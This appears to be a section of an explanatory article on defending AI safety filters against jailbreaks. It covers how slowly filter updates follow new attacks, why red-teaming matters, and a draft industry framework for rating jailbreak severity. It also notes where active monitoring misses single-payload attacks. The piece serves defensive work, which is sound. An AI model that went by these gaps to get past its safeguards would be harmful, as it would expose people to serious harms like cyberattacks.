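### Attacks that nobody notices

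Requiring human confirmation makes Sangfor's filter harder to poison than one that labels its own data, and Ming and colleagues say they keep the requirement for that reason. But it also prevents any update from starting until somebody notices the threat. If people use an attack on a new subject five times a day and the novelty score flags every use, a cluster reaches 30 members after six days, whereas it would take two and a half years if one careful person used the attack once a month.

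Developers can start with fewer examples. In tests by Peng and colleagues, one example of each attack strategy was often enough, though someone still has to find that example. Active monitoring can find an attack after a single success, but it looks for reusable techniques and would probably miss an attack that works with only one payload.

Updating works best against harms that add up over many uses. If 1,000 people would eventually use a trick to get spam written, stopping it after the first 30 prevents 97% of the harm. But an update comes too late if the first person to use a trick gets what they need for a biological weapon. It also comes too late once a competitor has learned the bakery's lemon cake recipe.

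For harms like these, developers have to discover an attack before an attacker first uses it. If a red team finds a technique before any attacker does, it can reduce the technique's exposure time to zero, which is a good reason to continue red-teaming after a filter is in use. A developer can also run each updated filter over stored conversations to find who used the attack before the fix. This doesn't undo the harm, but the developer can close those accounts or warn the people affected.

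### Deciding what to fix first

When several attacks are waiting for a fix, the developer needs a way to rank them. In late 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft system for rating jailbreaks. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that it is meant to give developers a common way to measure how severe a jailbreak is and to help them identify which weaknesses need attention. It covers only jailbreaks that get past safeguards against cyberattacks.

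According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the draft gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3:

| | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | About as capable as a model without safeguards |
| Scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to guide it | A novice can run it with little effort |
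| Ease of discovery | Needs a lot of money, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical, but the capability gain limits how far the other scores can move it. A jailbreak that anyone can use to overload a website therefore gets a low rating if attackers can already buy that service elsewhere. A score of 0 means that ordinary policies and security ratings are enough to handle the jailbreak, not that a developer should ignore it.

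This order of priorities makes sense for a filter that protects against a few serious harms. Suppose one jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain and 0 for ease of discovery, while another scores 1 and 3. A developer who only counted reports would start by fixing the second jailbreak, because many more people would be using it. The Forum's emphasis on capability gain could put the first one ahead.

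Ratings can go out of date as quickly as filters do. If somebody posts a secret technique on a forum, its ease of discovery could rise from 0 to 3 overnight. Its capability gain can also fall, because the draft compares each jailbreak with the models and tools available at the time. A developer would need to rate the whole queue again whenever either changed.

The four scores also leave out the false positives a fix would cause. Blocking one jailbreak might require a filter to refuse many harmless questions from security staff, while blocking another might affect almost nobody. A developer choosing between them should consider the false positives as well as the rating.

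The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the system before then. Anthropic had already drafted a scale with some of its partners, and Tom's Hardware notes that it closely resembles the Forum's. A shared scale could help settle the disputes over severity that Gleave describes, but developers would still decide for themselves how soon to act.
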